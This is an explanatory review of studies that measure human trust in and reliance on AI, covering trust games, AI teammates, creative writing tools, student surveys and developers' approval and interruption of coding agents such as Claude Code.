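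The people who played the AI trusted their partners less than the developers in all-human pairs did (3.57 against 3.85). Distrust of machines can't easily explain this, because they had no reason to think their partner was a machine. Perhaps their partners wrote more coldly to a supposed AI, or perhaps pretending to be one was alienating. If the label made the conversation worse for both sides, some of the lower trust in the "AI" may have been a reaction to the conversation.

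The best evidence on behaviour is the teams' performance, which depended on how much of the private information they used. Pairs averaged 13.82 with an "AI" and 13.91 when all members were human. Trios averaged 16.91 and 16.93, respectively. A team that ignored its AI would have lost points, so people apparently used the AI's information about as much as a human's. But the score reflects information from every member, so it doesn't measure reliance on the AI separately. The private information was also always correct, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught a mistake.

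### Sending money to a machine

In the trust game, a player receives a stake and chooses how much of it to send to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. If a player has 100 points and sends 60, her partner receives 180. She ends up with 130 points if the partner returns 90, but only 40 if the partner returns nothing.

*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes the game as measuring willingness to accept vulnerability. But the amount a player sends isn't a pure measure of behavioural trust, because she may also send points out of generosity or because she likes to gamble.

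Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, used the trust game to test the worry that people trust humanlike chatbots too much. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Each person chatted for at least four minutes about everyday topics, such as food, with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One version had a human name, emoji, an informal style and a varying response speed. Another was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions. A third had all of these features, and a fourth had none. Everyone knew the chatbot was an AI. Afterwards, they played one round of the game with it for real money.

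The researchers measured anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that isn't human, separately from trust. People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, but they did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. Across the whole sample, neither stated trust nor the amount of money people sent rose significantly, and the amount sent was practically the same for both versions. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. People did engage more with the most humanlike version, sending it more messages.

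Brazilians reported more trust in a humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a human name and style but no added warmth. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

Ratings of anthropomorphism depend on how researchers ask. In a study of 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it in a questionnaire. But when people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They more often mentioned the flow of the conversation and the speed of the replies.

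Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people saw the humanlike chatbot as no more capable and no closer to sharing their goals, so their trust didn't rise. Shared goals matter in a trust game, but capability hardly does, since any partner can return points. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the game tests benevolence and integrity more than ability, so a person might refuse to send an AI 50 points but still let it write her report.

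The instructions may also have hidden an effect of humanlike design. The researchers told participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. In a single-round game, such a partner should return nothing, however friendly it was in the chat, so every participant had the same strong reason to send little. Those who sent points anyway may have been gambling or may not have believed the instructions.

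This experiment compared more and less humanlike AIs, with no human partner. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing an AI with a human. Its 3,552 participants played the trust game and four other two-player games, in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people trusted and cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for their partner. They expected it to be selfish, though its choices were mostly generous. When they weren't sure whether a human or an AI was deciding, they behaved as they would with a human. Players who had the option let ChatGPT decide for them about 40% of the time, and more often if their partner wouldn't find out.

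People showed less behavioural trust when they knew an AI was deciding, and making an AI seem more human did not increase it. But in these games ChatGPT acted for another person rather than as a teammate. That person kept the winnings, and some players may have resented them for not making the decision. The games were also single encounters between strangers, and someone who had seen ChatGPT return a fair share ten times might well start sending it more.

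### Who does the talking

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment that put a working AI into groups of people. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) describes the experiment and its weaknesses. Thirty-three groups of undergraduates discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue for 18 minutes in a text chat. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI called "Clever Lamarr", which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

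The AI talked more than anyone else in its groups. Its messages were the most consistent with its own earlier ones but added the least new information. Students in these groups responded less to each other than students in all-human groups did, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued students felt. These effects appeared early in the discussion.

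How much an AI talks is a poor measure of the group's trust, because the AI's designers determine how often it posts. In the trivia tournament, teams could mute an AI, so leaving it on was a decision to rely on it. Nixon and colleagues assigned the AI to its groups, and the students may have let it talk while ignoring most of what it wrote. To measure reliance, a researcher would have to trace which of the AI's proposals ended up in the group's decision, and whether the students had questioned them first. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same laboratory, comes a little closer to this, finding that a GPT-4 teammate took the lead in planning and decisions while remaining socially detached. But its influence on decisions may have come from persistence as much as from the group's trust.

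It is also unclear how much of the social harm was due to the AI. Graffius points out that groups with an AI had two humans instead of three, which changes how people interact even without an AI. Nixon and colleagues didn't vary how much the AI talked, so they can't show that its dominance made students feel less valued. The students might have contributed less for some other reason, and the AI might have talked more as a result.

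Another experiment found no effect on how much people talked. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), learners solved problems in groups, some of which included an undisclosed AI. The median learner wrote 10 messages without an AI, 12 with a supportive AI and 11 with a contrarian one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The groups also shared the talking about equally in all three conditions. The two results are compatible, since people can write just as many messages and still respond less to each other.

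Hiding the AI separates the effect of its behaviour from that of its label. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports on 905 people who worked in teams of three with undisclosed AI teammates. They rarely noticed the AI, but its persona still changed how the team worked together. The fitness-app experiment instead kept the writing style similar and changed the label. Behaviour and label can both matter, and a study that puts a talkative, openly artificial AI into a group can't separate their effects.

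Clever Lamarr is also a poor guide to current AI teammates. It ran on a small model and could write only about 40 words at a time. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested much newer models on teamwork, including how they handle conflict and when they take the initiative. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.2 and the far cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 51.7. Current models differ so widely that one weak model can't represent AI teammates in general. The benchmark doesn't measure people's trust, though. A more capable AI could also dominate a group more easily, since its contributions would be harder to ignore.

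These groups had little time to develop trust by seeing a teammate fail, watching it recover and deciding whether to depend on it again. The students in the rescue exercise had 18 minutes, and the fitness-app teams had at most 40 minutes to discuss their designs. The rescue groups could also have reached a decision without the AI, whereas the fitness-app teams needed information from their "AI", which was a person pretending to be one. That person was more of a teammate than the real AI, in the sense that the others' success depended on them. Field experiments in which people and AI make advertisements together involve more realistic work.

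### Checking with the other human

A human teammate can also affect how much people rely on an AI. In *When Teams Embrace AI*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran two-hour online workshops in which nine pairs of people, mostly design students, created stage designs inspired by a Dylan Thomas poem. The pairs used Midjourney to generate images and could also use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). None of the participants had much experience with such tools. The researchers recorded the sessions and interviewed each person afterwards.

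Han and colleagues report that participants tended to trust their human partner more than the AI, and accepted the AI's output only if it fitted with their own ideas. Partners regularly asked each other what to type and what they thought of the results. One said he would find the output more reliable if he could check it with somebody. Most saw the AI as a tool, though a few compared it to a colleague or a design student. One participant liked having it as a neutral third party because "we don't need to worry about its feelings". He treated it differently from a human teammate, but more out of convenience than distrust.

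Han and colleagues suggest that having a human partner reduced people's reliance on the AI. They couldn't test this because they had no group of people working alone, and some of what they saw points the other way. In two cases, talking to a partner led people to keep AI output they might otherwise have thrown away. One woman thought a set of images didn't match the mood of the poem until her partner's comments changed her mind. She said she would probably have dismissed the images if she had been working alone. Another pair were puzzled by an image that didn't match their idea, but after discussing it they connected it to a line in the poem and included it in their final selection.

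The participants also relied on the AI in ways that a study of their image choices would miss. One pair had ChatGPT pick out key words from the poem so they wouldn't have to keep rereading it. They judged the resulting images carefully, but those images already depended on ChatGPT's reading of the poem.

When two designers agree on an image of a broken moon, their agreement shows that they both like it, but not whether they judged it well or one talked the other into it.

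## How is trust measured when there is no right answer?

Nobody can mark a stage design right or wrong, so researchers can't sort people's use of an AI into correct reliance and over-reliance as they did with the hotel reviews. Generative tasks also lack the separate first answer that the judge-adviser design requires. A writer who asks an AI for the opening of a ghost story often has no opening of her own, only a mood or a setting. Researchers could make her write the whole story before showing her the AI's version, but revising a finished story is a different task from starting one with the AI, and she might not want to throw away her own work.

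Editing also makes trust harder to measure. A numerical estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, but there is no such scale between two stories. A writer may keep the AI's plot but reword the dialogue and drop the ending, or she may reject three drafts and take from them only the idea of setting the story in winter. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, point out that a conversation with a language model can run to many rounds, some of which have little direct connection with the final result. This makes it hard to trace a mistake back to the exchange that caused it.

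Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring whether people achieve their goals, along with longer-term outcomes, instead of whether they agree with the model. Researchers then have to find out what each person's goal was.

### What comic authors want from an AI

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path* that trust needs a different definition in creative work. They watched 16 digital comic authors draft a comic about school, using ChatGPT for the storyline and main character's design, and Midjourney to draw the character. After each step, they classified how much the author had delegated, on a scale from doing everything alone to accepting the AI's entire output. In every step, at least half of the authors accepted the AI's work whole or with slight changes.

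The researchers then asked how much the authors would delegate in future. In 28 of the 48 cases (16 authors, three steps each), the answer differed from how much the author had just delegated, and in 23 of those 28 the author wanted to delegate less. Ten authors mentioned a loss of agency, ten mentioned unoriginal output, and thirteen complained about the effort of prompting the AI to get what they wanted, all of which could happen even with a perfectly accurate AI.

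Kim and colleagues therefore propose that trusting an AI in creative work means expecting it to offer original ideas and to carry out the author's intention with little prompting. (Their wording defines trust as the AI's ability to do this, but trust is an attitude, so the definition makes more sense as an expectation about that ability.) The proposal fits Mayer and colleagues' question "trust them to do what?" It keeps their idea of ability but changes what the AI has to be able to do. Standard questionnaires would miss much of this. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies measure whether people find a system reliable, accurate or easy to use. A comic author could rate an AI highly on all three and still expect it to produce a dull plot.

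The two halves of the definition can conflict, since an original idea is one the author didn't have in mind. In Han and colleagues' workshops, the designers who got the broken moon had not described it in their prompts, but they were delighted with it and put it in their final selection. Midjourney had not followed their instructions, but it had given them a good idea. Whether they should trust it more or less after that depends on whether they next wanted it to follow instructions or to give them another good idea.

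To measure trust under this definition, Kim and colleagues suggest comparing what people expect with what they get. If an author expects a plot to rate 8 out of 10 for originality and it rates 4, she trusted the AI too much. If she expects a 3 and gets a 6, she trusted it too little. This method needs someone to rate the result. Readers can judge originality, but only the author can say how closely a drawing matches what she intended, and her intention may change when she sees the drawing. The gap also measures how accurate her expectations were rather than what she did.

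Researchers can fix the intended result in advance by giving people something to reproduce. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants had to recreate set diagrams, and their money bids served as a behavioural measure of reliance on generative AI. Unlike ratings, bids put money at stake. But in this kind of task the researchers choose the intended result, and participants don't need to be original.

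### How much of the AI's text ends up in the writer's

A more direct approach is to compare the finished text with what the AI wrote. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to read an O. Henry short story in which Bob waits for an old friend, Jimmy, who turns out to be a policeman and has him arrested. Each person did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. In the analytical task, they judged whether Bob was wise to wait, and the suggestion was a complete one-paragraph answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the final scene from Jimmy's point of view, and the suggestion was a five-point outline with a note on what to focus on.

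Welzel and Vincent measured four kinds of similarity. The simplest is the Jaccard coefficient:

lexical similarity = different words that appear in both texts / different words that appear in either text

If the AI writes "Bob waits because he trusts his friend" and a participant writes "Bob trusts his old friend and waits", the sentences share five of their nine distinct words, so the score is 5/9, or 0.56. "Jimmy betrays Bob because duty matters" and "Duty matters because Bob betrays Jimmy" would score 1, the maximum, even though they reverse who betrays whom. The structural measure also considers parts of speech. For the semantic measure, a language model converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the researchers compare the lists. The sentiment measure is how closely the two texts match in positive, negative and neutral tone.

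Two people who write about the same story will use some of the same words even if neither has seen the other's work. To allow for this, Welzel and Vincent also compared the unaided texts with the suggestion that their writers hadn't seen:

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Analytical task: without / with AI | Creative task: without / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.104 / 0.128 | 0.082 / 0.087 |
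| Structural | 0.035 / 0.061 | 0.015 / 0.021 |
| Semantic | 0.670 / 0.707 | 0.615 / 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 / 0.147 | 0.011 / 0.036 |

The lexical, structural and sentiment scores rose significantly in the analytical task, but only the sentiment score did in the creative task. Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory, and the differences are so small that we can infer little about any one writer from their score. Many people who never saw the suggestion must have matched its wording more closely than some who did.

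The experiment can't show whether people rely on AI less in creative writing, because the creative task came with an outline and the analytical task with a full answer. Participants' own reports suggest they relied on it more, since 22 people said they used the suggestion in the creative task and only 15 in the analytical task, though the two groups were about the same size. Someone who follows a five-point outline has taken the AI's plan for the scene, but their text will share almost no wording with it as a result. Similarity scores detect copied language much better than borrowed ideas, which may matter more in a story.

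A writer who knows about the score can also change it. In a follow-up, four students wrote in an editor with live bars showing how similar their text was to the AI's. One tried to lower the bars, which she could have done by paraphrasing. Another decided from the bars that he had room to rely on the AI more.

Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "over-reliance" for cases where someone has shown that adoption does harm. They say adoption becomes a concern when writers don't realise how much the AI has shaped their text, when it defeats the purpose of the task, or when the text misrepresents what the writer thinks. Their similarity scores can't establish any of these.

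### A story that keeps 60% of the draft

Suppose a writer asks an AI for a 1,000-word ghost story and keeps 600 of its words in the version she sends to a magazine. By most standards, keeping 60% of the AI's text is high adoption. But that figure is incomplete without the AI's share of the final story, which is 60% if her version is 1,000 words long but only 20% if she has expanded it to 3,000.

A researcher would need to know how good the story is before calling this over-reliance. If readers who don't know where it came from prefer it to what she writes alone, the AI has probably helped her. If the 600 words include a stale ending that she could easily have improved, she should have changed more.

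Her goal matters as well. A magazine may only need a good story, but a writing course is meant to teach her to write one. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Fan and colleagues in which students who wrote with AI improved their essays more than the comparison groups but learned no more about the subject. If she is a student, the same 600 words could be good and still fail as an exercise because she learned little from writing them.

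The researcher should also find out whether the writer considered alternatives. She may have asked for five drafts, read them all and kept 600 words of the best one because they suited her. Or she may have pasted in the first draft and cut the last 400 words to fit the page. Either way, she kept 60% of a 1,000-word draft. The researcher could use a log of the session to tell which she did, though an experienced writer might recognise a good first draft at once and need no others.

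Finally, an editor could ask her to defend what she kept, such as why the ghost never speaks. She may explain that its silence makes the narrator seem unreliable, or she may have no idea. An explanation is some evidence that she judged the passage and didn't just let it through, but it isn't conclusive, since people can think of reasons afterwards for choices they never really made.

### When more adoption goes with better writing

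An experiment at Ca' Foscari University of Venice tested whether the texts were any good. Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, asked 360 people, mostly economics students, what they would create if they could create something with their thoughts alone. They had about 15 minutes to write 150 words. The 212 people in the AI groups could use ChatGPT however they liked, and the other 148 had no AI. Four outside readers scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10 without knowing that some of the writers had AI. (The researchers also varied how they paid the writers, with little effect.)

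People with access to ChatGPT scored 0.30 points higher than people without it, after an adjustment for differences such as text length. The 49 who had access but never sent a message did no better than people without access, while those who used it scored 0.41 points higher. Atzori and colleagues conclude that the whole gain came from active use. They assigned access at random, so they can be fairly confident that access helped, but people who chose to use ChatGPT may have differed in other ways from those who ignored it.

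The researchers also measured how closely each text matched everything ChatGPT had written in the conversation. Texts with more overlap tended to score higher. An increase of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 overlap scale, about the usual spread between participants, was associated with a creativity score roughly a quarter of a point higher. If adopting ChatGPT's text were a sign of over-reliance, the texts most like ChatGPT's would be expected to score worst.

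But high overlap can arise in different ways. One participant may ask ChatGPT for an idea and copy the answer. Another may paste in her own finished text and ask for better grammar, so the reply will consist mostly of her own words and her final version will match it closely. Zhu and Zou, in an earlier experiment that Atzori and colleagues discuss, distinguished such cases by checking whether the person or the AI had introduced each key word first. Texts in which more of the key words came from the AI were less creative. Atzori and colleagues found no such harm in their data. When they accounted for overlap, asking for ideas had no detectable effect of its own, and people who asked for ideas did better mainly because they also used more of ChatGPT's language.

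Counting messages doesn't show how much people relied on the AI either, because a long exchange may mean that someone is leaving everything to the AI or that they are hard to please. Scores rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell, but the average was around three, so the fall depends on a few heavy users. They may have overworked their texts, or kept asking because the writing was going badly. Among the comic authors Kim and colleagues studied, those who delegated more sent more prompts when they designed and drew their characters, but fewer when they developed the storyline.

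Readers' scores also don't measure how varied the ideas are across writers. Each reader saw only four texts, so none would have noticed if dozens of writers had submitted the same idea. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which people writing with a language model produced less diverse ideas and converged on similar phrasing, even after they stopped using it. Relying on the AI might therefore help each writer but make the group's work less varied. A high score is also weaker evidence of a writer's own creativity when she has AI. In Venice, a separate test of creative potential predicted the readers' scores only among people who had to write without it.

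### Ten things a paperclip supposedly can't do

Researchers can create an answer key by putting faults into the AI's suggestions. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, did this with a well-known creativity test that asks people for unusual uses of a household object, in this case a paperclip. An assistant offered 20 suggestions that participants could copy freely. Ten were possible, such as resetting a router or hanging up holiday ornaments. The other ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. The study measured over-reliance by counting the impossible uses each participant submitted.

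In a five-day study at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For some, the model had summaries of their previous conversations. For others, it had a profile based on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. A control group talked to a model that had no information about them. The researchers wanted to know, among other things, whether people would be less critical of suggestions from a personalised model, and they tested this at the end of the study.

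Giving the model a memory or a profile had no detectable effect on how many impossible uses people submitted. Compared with the control group, people whose model remembered them submitted 0.12 more on average, and people whose model had a profile submitted 0.17 more. Both differences could easily be chance, and the sample was large enough that an increase of much more than half a suggestion out of ten is unlikely. The memory group did copy 0.48 more of the *possible* uses than the control group (p = 0.027), but this result was exploratory and wasn't corrected for the study's many other comparisons, so it may not hold up. If it does, these people accepted more good suggestions without accepting detectably more bad ones, which would count as an improvement in a decision task. It's harder to call it an improvement here, because a use copied from a list isn't the person's own idea, and the scoring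 ignores originality.

Over the five days, people in all three groups came to rate the model as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. But they did the paperclip test only once, so it can't show whether their over-reliance grew along with these ratings. The test might also have missed an effect of the conversations, which were about relationships and could have changed how people take relationship advice without changing how they take suggestions about paperclips.

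The answer key is questionable too. The "impossible" list includes using the paperclip as a compass needle, which works if you straighten and magnetise it, and picking a deadbolt lock, which some people can do with bent paperclips. A participant who knew this and accepted either idea would be scored as over-relying.

The payment rules also make the count hard to interpret. Participants expected 10 cents for each valid use, up to 20 uses, and another $2 if all 20 were valid. Someone who copied the whole list could expect $1 for the ten good uses, the same as if she had picked out only those ten. Checking the list would therefore earn her nothing extra unless she hoped to think of ten more valid uses herself. If she copied everything, she would get the worst possible score for over-reliance, even if she didn't believe that a paperclip could slice bread.

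Liu and colleagues planted plausible false information in a language model's answers while 77 people used it for more ordinary work: solving a quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip. They measured over-reliance by how far the false information affected the final work, and logged every click, keystroke and scroll. People who over-relied more tended to skip the task instructions at the start, copy whole sections and keep going back to the model's answers. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the false information. People who over-relied less read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

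Such logs could be useful in tasks without an answer key, where researchers have no other evidence to use. But it's uncertain whether the same behaviour indicates the same trust in those tasks. Pasting in a whole paragraph is risky when it may contain a false train time, but much less risky when the writer has read it and likes it. The participants also had limited freedom to act on any distrust of the model. Liu and colleagues set the time limits so that people would need its help, and warned them that they might lose some of their pay if they didn't use it and take the experiment seriously.

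Researchers can also put errors into complete drafts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counted accepting a faulty draft as over-reliance and rejecting a sound one as under-reliance.

In a real newsroom, errors occur without researchers planting them. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes journalists who made short news videos with an AI tool, and an editor who reviewed the results. The editor found 15 major errors, including 11 from the AI that the journalists had accepted and kept in the filmed videos. This task is more realistic than listing uses for a paperclip, and the editor could object to awkward phrasing as well as factual mistakes. But the count includes only the errors that remained in the videos. If the journalists had caught a hundred others, 11 would be a good result, and if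 the AI wrote most of the scripts, it would be expected to account for most of the errors.

### Is it still a creative task?

One objection to planted errors is that they turn a creative task back into a decision task. Once ten of the paperclip uses are wrong by design, the participant is making 20 yes-or-no judgements, each with a right answer. Liu and colleagues chose their tasks partly because the outcomes were clear and measurable, and a short story has no such outcome. This kind of experiment shows whether people notice a false statement, but not whether they would notice a clichéd plot or let the AI talk them out of a better one.

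Researchers can compare trust in decision tasks and creative tasks by measuring the share of bad suggestions a person accepts in each. This would show, for example, whether someone who accepts bad advice about hotel reviews also accepts bad suggestions when she writes. Creative work also involves many small decisions with right answers. A novelist who lets an AI put a telephone in a medieval castle has made a mistake, unless the anachronism is deliberate.

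The reply works for checking facts but not for taste. If people who catch errors in hotel reviews also catch them in trip plans, that shows something about how carefully they check, but not how they treat suggestions that are mediocre but not wrong. Researchers could get closer to creative judgement by asking the writer to say in advance what the story must do. She might state that the ghost in her story must never appear. The researchers would then have the AI show the ghost on the second page and see whether it is still there in the final version. This would test the faithful execution of an intention, which is one half of Kim and colleagues' definition. Readers would still have to judge originality.

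### Asking students how they rely on AI

Hossain and Nawmi used a survey to measure reliance instead of scoring it as right or wrong. They argue that academic writing has no single recommendation to accept or reject, and that people can depend on an AI in several ways that have different consequences for learning. They wrote 20 statements about using AI and asked 382 undergraduates at an American university to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

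The statements cover four types of reliance. Strategic reliance means planning how to use the AI and checking what it produces. Instrumental reliance means giving it limited jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence. Dialogic reliance means developing ideas in back-and-forth conversation. Dependent reliance means handing over the work and accepting the result with little scrutiny. One of the statements for this type is about accepting output "by default". Students agreed most with the statements about checking (5.11 on average) and least with those about dependence (2.64). Only 17 of the 382 students scored higher on dependence than on every other type.

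Hossain and Nawmi then interviewed 14 of the students to see whether their accounts matched the scale. All 14 described a mixture of types that changed with the assignment, so it would be a mistake to label someone a "dependent" student. Seven described outsourcing their work to an AI, but always in the past tense. One had used it for almost all her assignments until she realised she wasn't learning anything. These students may have grown more careful, or they may not want to admit to an interviewer what they still do. If students are also reluctant to admit it on the questionnaire, the scale will underestimate the kind of reliance that most worries teachers.

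These interviews compare one self-report with another. Hossain and Nawmi also asked students what they used AI for and how it helped, but they didn't look at conversation logs or have anyone grade the essays. The new scale therefore measures *reported* reliance, which is closer to behaviour than a question about trust but still isn't observed behaviour. Hou and colleagues went a little further with their earlier scale for group problem-solving by examining students' chat histories, though only for those with high scores.

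Some of the answers are hard to take at face value. Students who said they checked the AI's output were only slightly less likely than others to say they depended on it (r = −0.09). Hossain and Nawmi take this as evidence that checking and dependence are separate. A student might well check every fact in a history essay but submit a lab report without reading it. However, some students may believe they check more than they do, and only a record of their work could show that. Asking students whether the AI makes them better writers would not help either, because those who reported more dependence also felt more capable when writing with it (r = 0.64).

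Even an accurate questionnaire answer may not show why a student behaved that way. One student interviewed had cut back on AI after a disputed accusation of cheating. That student, acting out of fear, could get the same score as one following a careful plan.

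## How is trust measured when the AI acts on its own?

Working with an agent leaves a fuller record of people's behaviour than working on an essay does, because people have to keep deciding what the agent may do. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out an instruction. In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. Users could approve or refuse each request, switch on automatic approval, or interrupt the agent while it worked. They could also have it write a plan first, then accept or reject the plan.

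Logs of these choices show what people did but, like the students' questionnaire answers, not why they did it. Each of the usual measures has explanations other than trust:

| Behaviour | What it may show about trust | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | The person expects the action to be safe | Habit, hurry, or a request too routine to think about |
| Switching approval off | The person will let the agent act unchecked | Annoyance with the default setting, or work that is easy to undo |
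| Interrupting | The person doubts what the agent is doing | Close attention, a slow agent, or a change of mind |
| Rejecting a plan | The person doubts the agent's judgement | A wish to refine the plan, or an unclear instruction |
| Reviewing the result | The person expects mistakes | Company rules, or a need to explain the work to others |
| Giving a large job in one instruction | The person thinks the agent needs little guidance | Skill at writing instructions, or no idea how to divide the job |

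People may choose to work without an agent for reasons other than distrust. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked when they chose to work without one. The most common answers were that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier (59%) and that they wanted to understand the problem or practise a skill (51%). Fewer (38%) said that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work, which comes closer to doubting its ability.

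### What people approve

Users of Claude Code approved 97% of single permission requests but rejected 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't show that people trust the agent's actions more than its plans, because a request to list the files in a folder gives a user almost nothing to object to, while a plan is long enough that many people will want to change something. Someone who rejects a plan because one step uses the wrong database may still expect the agent to do the other steps well. An approval rate also has the same weakness as the agreement rate in decision tasks, since it doesn't show how many requests a careful person would have refused.

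Time pressure can raise the rate too. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

People who review an agent's code carefully can still be careless about approving its actions. Those actions can do harm that leaves no trace in the finished code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measuring trust by code review would therefore give a different picture of these people than measuring it by approvals.

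The 61% is high partly because it includes every developer who often approved at least one of seven types of action without checking. The share of all developers who did this for a given type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were more careful about four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to personal data.

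Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. But all these figures are self-reported, and people who follow news about these problems may also be more willing to admit their own lapses.

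The developers also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and writing documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. This suggests that an agent's autonomy depends more on the developer than on the activity. But about 70% of the variation came from neither source, so a developer may still give an agent much more autonomy in some activities than in others. Some of the variation between developers may also arise because they use the scale differently, with one rating a level of autonomy as 4 and another rating the same level as 3.

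When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes. In Mayer and colleagues' model, these changes lower the risk of an action without necessarily raising trust. A developer who can undo everything may stop requiring approval for the agent's actions without thinking any better of the agent.

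### Why automatic approval and interruptions can rise together

Experienced users of Claude Code use automatic approval more than new users do, and they also interrupt the agent more. We would not expect this if automatic approval showed trust and interruption showed distrust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops working.

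Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Suppose the marketing manager has her AI send a campaign in batches of a hundred emails. In the first month she approves each batch, and she refuses one when she notices a wrong discount code. Six months later she lets the AI send the batches while she watches the log, and she presses stop when she notices a wrong code. She catches the same mistake both times, but only the second counts as an interruption. Her trust may have grown even though she interrupts more, because she now accepts the risk that some customers will get a wrong code before she stops the AI.

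The length of the turns could produce the same pattern, because interruptions can become more common per turn while becoming rarer per action. In a later study of Claude Code, novices' instructions led to an average of about five actions each, and experts' to about 12. If new users interrupted 5% of five-action turns, they would interrupt once per 100 actions. If experienced users interrupted 9% of 12-action turns, they would interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because the later study grouped people by their expertise in the task, not by how many sessions they had completed.

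Many interruptions happen for reasons other than distrust. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. A language model inferred these reasons from the transcripts, so it may have missed any that users didn't write down. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues more often described interruptions as corrections, with 65% stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked for.

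How often people interrupt also depends on the agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and users have less reason to interrupt an agent that asks the right question early. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop may reflect greater trust or just fewer mistakes to correct.

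Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but it didn't ask users how much they trusted the agent. It also points out that new users started with manual approval because that was the default, so some of the rise may come from people changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so users who get that far may have been more willing to let it run from the start.

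People can also be less involved for practical reasons. In Anthropic's study of agents that other companies had built on its models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of them, so the lower figure is unlikely to mean that people trust agents more with harder work.

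### How much work one instruction sets off

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compared novices and experts across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the user or the agent had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

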